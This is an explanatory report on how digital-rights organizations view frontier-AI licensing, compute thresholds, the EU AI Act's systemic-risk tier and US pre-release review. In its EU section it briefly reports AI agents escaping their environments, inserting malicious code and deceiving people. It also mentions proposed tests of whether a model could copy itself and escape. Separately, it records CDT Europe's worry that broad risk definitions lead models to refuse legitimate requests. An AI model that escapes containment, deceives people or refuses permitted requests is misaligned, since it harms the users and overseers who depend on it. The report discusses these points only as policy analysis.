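# What Digital-Rights Organizations Say About Licensing and Compute Thresholds for Frontier AI

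## The organizations and the rules they are responding to

Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have adopted or proposed rules that apply only to the most capable AI models. Some would require developers to get a license before releasing such a model. Others attach duties to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing, require cloud companies to check who is renting their machines, or restrict which foreigners may use the finished model. Many of these rules have drawn comment from digital-rights organizations, which are non-profits whose main mission is civil liberties or human rights in the use of technology. These organizations had already spent decades arguing over wiretapping, encryption and online censorship.

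Only each group's own documents, read with their dates in mind, can show what it objects to, on what grounds, and whether those grounds stay the same from one rule to the next. A group that opposed a licensing agency in 2023 was not also taking a position on a disclosure law passed in 2025, and a group's silence about a rule is not evidence of support or opposition.

### The organizations

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), based in San Francisco, was founded in 1990. Its *Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2023 briefing for Congress, lists its causes as user privacy, free expression and innovation, and its methods as lawsuits, policy analysis, grassroots activism and building technology. Because innovation is one of its causes, a complaint about burdens on small developers fits its mission. On June 4, 2026, EFF policy analyst Matthew Guariglia testified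 about frontier models before a House subcommittee. Two weeks later, Noble and McSherry's *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (2026) described a court brief that EFF and its allies had filed against the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

People who had left EFF founded the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) in Washington in 1994. Its Brussels office, CDT Europe, works on European Union law. CDT's *January U.S. Newsletter* (2026) describes the group's AI work as advocacy for "responsible, rights-protecting development and deployment." CDT goes to court less often than EFF and does more of its work through comments to agencies and joint letters. On September 9, 2026, for instance, CDT and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI-policy advocacy group, led a coalition that asked President Trump to publish the government's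 procedure for reviewing new models.

Access Now was founded in 2009, after Iran's disputed presidential election, and works internationally, mostly with people whom governments are likely to monitor. Its *Oral Statement* (2026), delivered at a United Nations meeting in Geneva on July 7, lists technical support, advocacy, small grants and conferences such as RightsCon among its methods. The statement calls for binding rules on surveillance technology and for model-sharing with "meaningful openness," so that poorer countries can build their own technical capacity. It does not address licensing or compute thresholds.

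Other groups that appear later are the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Public Knowledge, both in Washington; European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of groups; and Mozilla, a non-profit foundation that also makes software, mainly the Firefox browser.

Digital-rights organizations do not include trade associations or free-market institutes, though these groups sometimes take the same side. For example, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute signed the September letter alongside Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future.

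### What a frontier model is, and how a law finds one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In EFF's statement to Congress, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, Guariglia (2026) said the term covers the language models that can analyze the most complicated questions and give the best answers. He counted five American companies at the frontier and said that today's frontier model "will probably not be at the frontier in a couple of months."

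That description is good but unworkable as a legal test, because a statute needs something a company can count. The usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, using a mass of data. Running more chips for longer means more operations, which have tended to produce more capable models. A developer can also estimate the total in advance from its chips and schedule, before anyone can test the model for dangerous abilities.

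Compute is only loosely linked to danger, though, as supporters of compute thresholds admit. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which supports them, calls compute "an imperfect proxy for risk" and recommends it only as a first filter. Under its proposal, crossing the threshold would lead to notification and closer examination of the model, and the results would inform which precautions are appropriate.

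The AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 House bill, would set its thresholds in dollars rather than in amounts of compute. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if their operator had also earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes the threshold in the executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 as classified, so the public cannot know what it is.

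### Where a rule can take hold

A government can step in at several points as a model moves from rented computers to the user.

The earliest is the rental of computing infrastructure. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a business to establish and record who its customers are. Here the business is a provider of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which rents out processing, storage or networking on which customers run their own software. Governments can also limit what a provider may rent out, and to whom. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on November 16 to address a loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent time on restricted chips through data centers outside China.

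A law on frontier AI must define which models it covers, by compute or some other test, and what their developers may do without permission. The strictest option is licensing, which requires developers to get government approval to train or release a model. A milder option is pre-release review, in which officials test a model before the public gets it. The order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary review. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes it as asking developers to submit models up to 30 days before sharing them with "trusted partners."

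Export controls can restrict who receives a finished model by requiring a license to give it to foreign countries or foreign nationals. In June 2026, the administration imposed them on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not identify foreign users in real time, as Lau and colleagues recount, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Restricting access is harder with open weights, because once a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, nobody can check who receives them.

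### Terms that are easy to confuse

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. A compute cap is an amount of computing power that nobody may exceed. The original text of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, set a threshold. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would owe transparency and incident reports but could continue training. *Keep the Future Human* proposes both: hard caps on computing, and a threshold at least ten times lower, below which developers would escape the strictest liability. EFF's 2023 briefing objected to caps, warning that "blanket limits on computing power" would harm innovation and be nearly impossible to enforce. It would be a mistake to quote that warning as EFF's view of thresholds.

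"Licensing" can mean two things in this debate. Model licensing concerns permission from the government, while copyright licensing concerns permission from the people who own the books, pictures and music in the training data. EFF has opposed mandates of both kinds, sometimes with the same argument. Writing for EFF in *California's A.B. 412*, Mullin (2025) said that a bill requiring developers to track and disclose every registered copyrighted work in their training data could crush startups. The same objection could be made to a licensing agency, but the disclosure duty gave officials no say over whether a model could be released. The federal CLEAR Act of February 2026 more closely resembles a model license. As the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) describes it, a developer would have to send the Register of Copyrights a summary of the works it had used before releasing a new model, though this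 requirement is only to give notice, not to get approval.

A duty to disclose also differs from a duty to obtain permission. California's frontier law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to a summary of Tam, in *United States*. They do not need the state's permission to release a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, as a full licensing regime that would require federal approval before release.

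Some schemes fall in between. The June 2026 order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, but HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls the order's review "not-so 'voluntary'," and the Center for American Progress titled its piece *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The American AI Security Act, a House bill, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access for a 30-day review, which the government could extend by another 30 days. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, release would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations, but a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

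Guariglia, testifying for EFF in June 2026, told Congress that companies should be free to release new models without asking the government for permission. He also called for the government to be transparent with Congress and the public. The testimony does not make clear what EFF thinks of disclosure duties on developers.

### Five grounds of objection

The complaints sort into five kinds, and one document can easily contain several of them.

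The surveillance objection is that a rule makes companies collect or hand over data about people without adequate safeguards. For example, a KYC rule might require cloud providers to keep passport copies for every foreign customer, with no limit on which agencies could ask for them. Much of Guariglia's testimony is also about surveillance, but the complaint there is about the government's use of AI to analyze Americans' data, not about frontier-model rules.

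The speech objection is that a rule restricts the publication or use of protected expression, including software. A law that required official approval before a researcher could publish model weights would raise this objection. The legal term is prior restraint, which a press article reposted by the advocacy group Encode AI explains as requiring government authorization before someone can express something. The First Amendment forbids prior restraint, but the article says only that there could be a constitutional problem if a model counts as expression.

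The incumbency objection is that a rule's costs shut out small developers and entrench large companies. EFF made a typical version of this objection in its 2023 briefing, writing that a commission with licensing power "would likely relegate the development of AI to Big Tech."

The wrong-target objection is that a rule regulates the technology, or a speculative catastrophe, when it should regulate harmful uses. In the same briefing, EFF rejected the idea that AI regulation is needed to avoid catastrophe and backed rules for automated decisions in hiring, housing and criminal justice. This objection does not always lead to a call for less regulation. *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026), from the research institute Data & Society, also criticized a narrow focus on "frontier" models in a laboratory, and called for oversight along the whole chain of development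 and deployment.

The last objection, arbitrary power, is that a rule gives officials discretion without published criteria, equal treatment or appeal. The coalition that CDT joined in September 2026 raised it against a review procedure whose terms the public could not read. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) also contains an incumbency objection. Its signatories feared that a framework shared only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source laboratories. EFF, EPIC and Access Now did not sign the letter.

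### Chronology

- May 16, 2023: At a US Senate hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposes a federal agency to license the most capable models.
- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which contains the first working compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024).
- January 29, 2024: The Commerce Department publishes a proposal for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud providers.
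- June 13, 2024: The European Union adopts its AI Act, which includes a compute threshold.
- September 29, 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, California's first frontier-model bill.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, California's frontier-model transparency law.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs the order on voluntary pre-release review, which FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, identifies as Executive Order 14409.
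- June 12, 2026: The administration imposes export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ten days after the order by RUSI's count.
- June 30, 2026: The Commerce Department rescinds those controls.
- July 2026: House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.
- Early August 2026: The administration reportedly completes its review framework and declines to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress.
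- September 9, 2026: CDT, Public Knowledge and others ask Trump to release the framework.
- September 14, 2026: A Senate draft would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, reports Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- September 29, 2026: Six AI and chip companies sign a voluntary commitment at the White House, which Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* dismisses as self-regulation.
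- October 1, 2026: Rep. Pramila Jayapal releases a plan for bank-style federal charters for AI companies, the subject of Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).
- November 10, 2026: Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduce the American AI Security Act.
- November 16, 2026: The Commerce Department issues its interim rule on restricted chips in overseas data centers.
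- December 4, 2026: Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier bills in Congress (MONITOR, a draft SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act), all of which would let the government block dangerous models.

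## Compute thresholds in American and European rules

A developer estimates how many operations its training run will take and compares the total with the threshold in the law. If the total is higher, the law's duties apply to the developer.

### The arithmetic

For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the usual estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give companies the formula C ≈ 6PD for checking their own models. C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments a model processes. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token, about two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to correct the parameters afterwards.

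The European Union sets its training-compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. American rules have mostly used 10^26 FLOP, including President Biden's revoked executive order, California's transparency law and the original text of the FRONTIER Act. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens falls below both thresholds, since its total is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

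| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Over the EU line? | Over the US lines? | Estimated computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No | $9 million |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No | $50 million |
| 2 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | $250 million |

The middle row is close to Meta's Llama 3 405B, which Austria's regulator RTR put at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the EU threshold at roughly 110 billion parameters and the American thresholds at 1.1 trillion.

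The formula needs adjusting for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion per token, its total would fall to about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at half their peak speed comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

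Either way, the European Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations might have used 10.4 × 10^24, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

### What it costs to reach the line

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, or almost four months on 25,000 chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments.

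Under the same assumptions, a training run at the EU threshold would cost $14 million. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gave a somewhat higher figure, in the tens of millions of euros.

The incumbency objection looks weak at these prices. A company that can spend $140 million on one training run can also pay people to write a safety report. Such a company may be young and much smaller than Google, but it isn't the researcher or small business that digital-rights groups usually have in mind. This doesn't settle whether the duties are worth their cost, but nearly everyone avoids that cost when the threshold is 10^26 operations.

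These cost estimates will go out of date, because the compute thresholds are fixed while the price of an operation falls. If computing becomes four times cheaper, a run at the American thresholds will cost $35 million and a run at the EU threshold $3.5 million. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, so a developer can also reduce its cost per counted operation by switching to faster, less precise arithmetic. By contrast, a threshold set in dollars allows more computation as prices fall. The $100 million in the AI Kill Switch Act buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP on the assumptions above.

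Fine-tuning is a separate worry because most small companies never train a large model from scratch, but train someone else's a little further on their own data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties under the EU guidelines only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model above the EU line, that means at least 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $4.6 million of chip time. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of that. Pinsent Masons reported that when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, drafted the guidelines, it assumed that no existing modification was large enough to count. If a law instead counted the original developer's compute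 against the fine-tuner, even a two-person company would exceed the EU line by fine-tuning a model already above it, however little compute the company added.

Lawmakers can also change the threshold. If they lowered it to 10^24 operations, it would cover training runs that cost about $1.4 million, and the complaint about small developers would be justified. A group that accepts today's threshold therefore has reason to ask who can lower it and by what procedure.

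In its 2023 briefing, EFF warned only against caps, or "blanket limits on computing power or the amount of hardware that can be utilized." Its two complaints, about innovation and enforcement, both apply to a cap. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends a cap that would make it illegal for an individual to own more than, say, eight unmonitored H100s. At the speed assumed above, eight H100s would need 99 years to reach the EU threshold. The cap would restrict hobbyists who are far below any threshold, and officials would have to search for hidden chips.

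The briefing does not discuss thresholds as triggers for duties. Its heading "Regulate Uses, Not the Technology" could support an objection to them, because a threshold sorts models by how developers built them, not by how people use them. EFF does not make that objection in the briefing, and it is unclear whether it has addressed such thresholds elsewhere.

### The European Union's systemic-risk tier

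The EU's AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, the lower level begins at 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language or turn text into images or video. Models with a narrow purpose, such as those that only transcribe speech, do not count as general-purpose even above that threshold.

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A run of 10^23 FLOP costs only about $140,000 on the assumptions above, so the Act reaches small developers at this level. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties under certain conditions, unless their models reach the upper level.

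The upper level covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk." A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official copy of the law, more than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a model meets this test. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities."

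A developer has to estimate the training compute before the main training run starts, since that is when it sets aside the chips. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure and explaining the method. A developer below the threshold has to keep counting, because any further training it does on the model, even after release, counts toward the same total.

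The developer can contest the result by arguing, under the European Commission's *Article 52*, that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The guidelines put the burden of proof on the developer, whose duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Promising safeguards does not help, but evidence that the model is well behind the most advanced models can. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, so the argument for a model just over 10^25 gets stronger each year.

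The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as upper-tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It considers factors such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A small developer's cheap model could be placed in the upper tier if it became very popular.

The Act limits this power, which might otherwise invite the arbitrary-power objection. It lists the criteria in an annex, and a provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the tier, subject to trade secrets. These provisions give the public much more than the unpublished American review procedure that CDT's coalition complained about in September 2026. The law still leaves much to judgment, and Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns systemic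 risk into a flexible yet uncertain legal category.

Providers in the upper tier must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion. They do not need permission to train or release a model. The duties took effect in August 2025, but providers got until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. Under the guidelines, companies releasing their first model in the tier are to receive "particular consideration."

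A year later, on August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers make the tier more than a disclosure rule, but it is still not a licensing system.

### The 2023 negotiations

The tier was a late addition to the Act. The Commission proposed the law in 2021, before ChatGPT, and wrote it around AI systems with particular uses, such as hiring or policing. In the second half of 2023, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, had to agree on how to handle general-purpose models. A compromise paper from the Council of the EU (2023) proposed using two quantitative thresholds to identify the riskiest ones.

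Some of the pressure for a compute threshold came from people worried about catastrophe. RCG, a group that studies global catastrophic risks, asked in its position paper *AI Act Trilogue* for a separate class of frontier models "initially defined by compute-based thresholds," with no exemption for open-source models. Google, by contrast, warned in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) that thresholds might be poor proxies for risk in such a young field.

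The big civil-society coalitions focused on other issues. In July 2023, EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights* (2023), backed by 150 organizations, set out demands for the negotiations. A later statement from Amnesty International (2023) and more than a hundred other groups concerned the rules for deciding which AI systems are high-risk. EDRi's statement came out months before the Council's compromise, so it can hardly be read as a judgment on the compute threshold. A limited search found no document from 2023 or later in which Access Now takes a position on the threshold, so its view is unknown.

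The Mozilla Foundation argued in *The AI Act and Foundation Models* that the EU's AI Act should cover any general-purpose system without one specific intended purpose, not only the large language and image models then in the news. It also wanted to stop developers from escaping responsibility with a standard disclaimer against high-risk uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, made the same point about disclaimers in *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023). It proposed letting the AI Office add duties for "uniquely capable or strategically significant" models and exempt some that serve the public, such as collaborative open-source projects.

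Those proposals reflect a worry that special rules for a few giant models would exempt everyone else. The law professor Philipp Hacker expressed this worry most directly, a day after the negotiators reached their deal. Hacker (2023) approved of the extra duties for systemic-risk models but objected that models below the threshold faced only transparency and copyright rules, with nothing on cybersecurity, content moderation or safety. On this view, 10^25 is too high a threshold for basic precautions. However, Hacker was not writing for a digital-rights organization, and Mozilla's argument was about the scope of the Act and did not specify a number.

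### CDT Europe and the Code of Practice

Once officials began filling in the details, CDT Europe made the opposite complaint, that the tier focuses too much on catastrophe. The Act left much of what the duties require to a Code of Practice. Companies do not have to sign the Code, but following it is the easiest way to show compliance. Its list of systemic risks would therefore determine which risks the largest developers looked for.

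In December 2024, CDT Europe (2024) told the drafters that their list of risks was "backwards." They had put cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons at the top and discrimination at the bottom, and had left out privacy and sexual-abuse imagery. CDT Europe saw little evidence that current or imminent models made weapons or cyberattacks much more likely than existing technology did, while bias in general-purpose models was already well documented. It asked the drafters to rank the risks by the evidence for them or make clear that the order meant nothing.

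The submission also objected on free-speech grounds that if the Code described these risks too broadly, companies would make their models refuse legitimate requests. The analysis that leads to a vaccine can look much like the analysis that leads to a weapon, and every political campaign tries to persuade people. CDT Europe recommended favoring safeguards that look at users' behavior over those that screen content.

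It also worried about small and open-source developers. The draft appeared to require every provider to have a policy restricting how people use its model, but most open-source licenses do not allow such restrictions. The draft also left unclear whether a project had to keep weights secret if it planned to publish them.

CDT Europe thought the third draft, from March 2025, was worse. It moved fundamental rights to an optional list, and companies would assess a risk from that list only if it was specific to their models' high-impact capabilities. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that this created two conditions where the Act had one. A model above the compute threshold was already likely to have a large impact, and CDT Europe thought that should be enough to trigger an assessment of its effects on rights. An ordinary bias can do a lot of damage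 when thousands of products run on the same model.

CDT Europe also argued that risks to rights met the drafters' own test. As an example of discrimination worsening with capability, it cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers.

The drafters made the change because they thought companies that build products on a general-purpose model should answer for rights violations, under the rest of the AI Act and other EU laws, since the model's developer cannot foresee every use. This argument has some merit, because a hiring tool's bias depends partly on the employer. But CDT showed that relying on those laws could leave large gaps. The Digital Services Act's risk assessments apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a chatbot developer may not run one. A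 product built on a systemic-risk model may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk categories. A company that buys access to a model usually can't retrain it, and under the draft it would receive little information about how the developer had tested for bias.

A joint letter to the Commission, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), also protested against the downgrading of fundamental rights and of protections against sexual-abuse imagery. Lazaro Cabrera, Harris and Caroli, in *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, said the draft relied on faulty logic. Caroli had helped write the Act as a European Parliament staff member. The final Code was a compromise that still left fundamental rights off the list of risks every provider in the tier must assess, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*.

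In 2024, CDT Europe called loss of control over autonomous models a fuzzy idea without clear evidence of severe risk. By October 2026, Uuk (2026) was reporting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had pointed to cases that summer of AI agents escaping their environments, inserting malicious code and deceiving people. This part of CDT Europe's case is now harder to defend, because it would be difficult to rank such risks last by strength of evidence. Its argument for assessing discrimination and privacy does not depend on that ranking, though, and the summer's incidents did not undermine it.

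The two complaints conflict less than they appear to. Hacker wanted more duties for models below the compute threshold, and CDT Europe wanted more rights protection for models above it. Neither asked the EU to drop the threshold, and CDT Europe's 2025 paper relied on it.

### Is compute the right measure?

The link between compute and ability can be loose, because better methods let developers get the same ability from fewer operations. If efficiency improves fourfold, an equivalent of the 400-billion-parameter model in the table takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which falls below the EU threshold. After the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported that European officials were considering an update of the threshold in response.

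Distillation is a second way to stay below the compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, which gives the small model some of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the large model does not count toward the small model's total.

However, the compute used to generate training text may count toward a model's total. If the 70-billion-parameter model is trained partly on a trillion tokens generated by the 2-trillion-parameter model, generating them adds about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. This raises the smaller model's total from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. Oddly, if the developer publishes those tokens, that compute no longer counts and the total falls back below the threshold. The Commission excludes this compute because nobody can reliably distinguish published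 synthetic text from other text on the internet.

The threshold also excludes compute spent after training, because Recital 111 covers only work meant to improve a model "prior to deployment." A model can often give better answers if it works through a problem at length before replying. An answer that takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning uses about a hundred times as much compute as one that takes 1,000.

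In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) argue for regulating AI through computing power, but they concede that some dangerous models are small. As Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations* noted, they accept that specialized models, such as those for protein folding, may need other policies. Biden's order tried to address this with a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Sastry and colleagues also warn that companies and other powerful actors might use government control of computing for their own ends, a worry that EFF would recognize.

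These concessions leave their main argument for compute intact. From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* quotes a passage that calls compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable," and a few companies make the chips. Large training runs need big data centers, governments can keep chips from a particular buyer, and operations can be counted. Counting matters most for a threshold because a developer can calculate a model's compute before training begins, whereas Recital 111 acknowledges that people may not understand the full range of its abilities until it is on the market. An ability test would be a better guide to danger, but it would come later and might miss something.

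Compute can therefore still serve as a first filter, and the objections apply most strongly to a law that relies on compute alone. The EU can at least designate a small but dangerous model or exempt a large but harmless one. Even so, the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) criticized the Act's "unidimensional" thresholds as a departure from technological neutrality, the idea that a law should not depend on how engineers build things.

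The EU's AI Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission has said it could change the figure or add further thresholds. In February 2026, the Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and put off work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

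Two months later Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were about to exceed a threshold set for the technology of 2023. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended other parts of the Act, did not change the threshold, which was still 10^25 in the official text of July 27, 2026.

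Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the 400-billion-parameter model from the tier, unless the Commission designated it. That would ease the burden on companies well behind the frontier, but it would strengthen Hacker's complaint, since more models would face only the basic duties. It would not address CDT Europe's complaint, which concerns what a company must look for once its model is in the tier. CDT Europe's two papers predate the Omnibus, so they cannot show what it thinks of that law or of a higher threshold.

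## Licensing and government approval before release

The EU's upper tier requires developers to notify the Commission, whereas a licensing law would make them wait for permission. OpenAI's chief executive and two senators proposed such laws in 2023, and EFF warned that summer that licensing would leave AI to the largest companies. In June 2026 President Trump created a review that he called voluntary but that some critics describe as licensing under another name.

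### How a licensing scheme would work

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license any AI project above a certain scale of capabilities. The agency would hold companies to safety standards and could revoke their licenses. In September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework for an AI law that also included licensing, run by an independent oversight body. Neither proposal was a bill, but together they show roughly how licensing would work.

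Altman thought a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which companies need a license, though he preferred a test based on what a model can do. The senators wanted to cover companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and companies whose models are used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. These companies would register with the oversight body and give it information about their models.

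The company would then have to supply evidence. The senators wanted license holders to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents, and wanted officials to be able to audit applicants. Altman suggested testing specifically whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and he wanted independent experts to confirm that models met the standards.

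Officials would then decide whether to grant the license. Both proposals gave few details about this step, the one that matters most to an applicant. They set no deadline for the decision and did not specify what result would cause a model to fail or how a company could appeal.

A successful applicant would have to keep the required programs running after release, and the agency could revoke its license if it stopped. Revocation would work for a model that runs only on the company's own servers, because the company can switch it off, but it would do little about open weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

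It was also unclear whether companies would need one license or a new one for every model. A bank with a charter can offer a new kind of account without applying for another charter, while a drug company needs approval for each drug. Requiring approval for each model would slow AI companies much more, since they release new models every few months.

### What EFF has said about licensing

In a July 2023 briefing for Congress, EFF warned that licensing would leave AI to "Big Tech." The briefing came out before the senators' framework, so it was responding to the general idea of a licensing commission. EFF saw serious risks for small businesses, researchers and others outside large corporations. The briefing also argued that policymakers can oversee AI better when more people outside the big companies understand it. If that is right, licensing that reduces the number of people working on AI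 also reduces the number who can spot dangerous mistakes.

In a 2025 post about its advice on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, EFF warned against entrenching the biggest companies with "AI licensing schemes." The phrase refers to copyright licenses for training data, though it is easy to misread as a judgment on Altman's agency. The "AI Licensing" section of the filing itself, *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025), discusses requiring developers to get authorization from rights holders before training on copyrighted works. Neither document discusses a government license to release a model.

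Earlier in the filing, EFF warns that regulating general-purpose tools too aggressively would favor large companies "that can afford legal battles" and push out academics and startups. That argument could also apply to a government licensing requirement, and the passage is a better source for EFF's 2025 view of model regulation than the "licensing" section.

Guariglia went further in his testimony of June 4, 2026, saying that limits on the models companies may release are "neither appropriate nor necessary to address AI risks." His emphasis also differed from EFF's in 2023, when it complained that licensing would hurt people who did not work for a large corporation. In a heading, Guariglia warned against centralized government control. He defended the right of companies in general, which includes the five American companies he counted at the frontier, to release models without asking permission.

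### Would better security make approval unnecessary?

Guariglia proposed securing government computer systems instead of limiting release. He wanted agencies to install security updates promptly, retire software that nobody maintains and disclose the vulnerabilities they find instead of saving them for spying. He also wanted public money for software written in memory-safe programming languages, which automatically prevent certain common bugs. He cited an estimate that at least 65 percent of software vulnerabilities come from a lack of memory safety.

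Fixing software bugs is a good answer to part of the problem. Suppose an attacker uses an AI model to look for a bug in an agency's payroll software. If the agency has already fixed the bug, the attack fails whichever model the attacker used, including a foreign one that no American agency could license. If officials instead hold back one American model, the bug remains, and an attacker could still find it with another model.

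But many likely targets do not belong to the government. Guariglia wanted officials to publish vulnerabilities so that private companies could fix them too, but a rural hospital may not have the staff to do so. He acknowledged that some systems may be impossible to patch. Rewriting old software can take years, and a much better model may arrive in months.

Hardening computers also does nothing about dangers outside computing, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen. The hearing was about cybersecurity, so Guariglia had little reason to discuss biology, but he still drew a conclusion about "AI risks" in general. His evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the government should fix its computers whether or not it reviews models.

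The government can review models before release and strengthen cyber defenses at the same time. Trump's order creating the review, issued two days before the hearing, also directed agencies to strengthen their cyber defenses and set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. A short delay before release can even help strengthen defenses if defenders get to use the model during that time.

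### Testing the incumbency argument

EFF's warning about Big Tech takes up one sentence. Spelled out, the argument behind it has four premises:

1. Complying with a licensing rule has a high fixed cost.
2. Small developers would fall under the rule.
3. The largest companies would shape the standards.
4. The harm from the resulting concentration would outweigh the safety gained.

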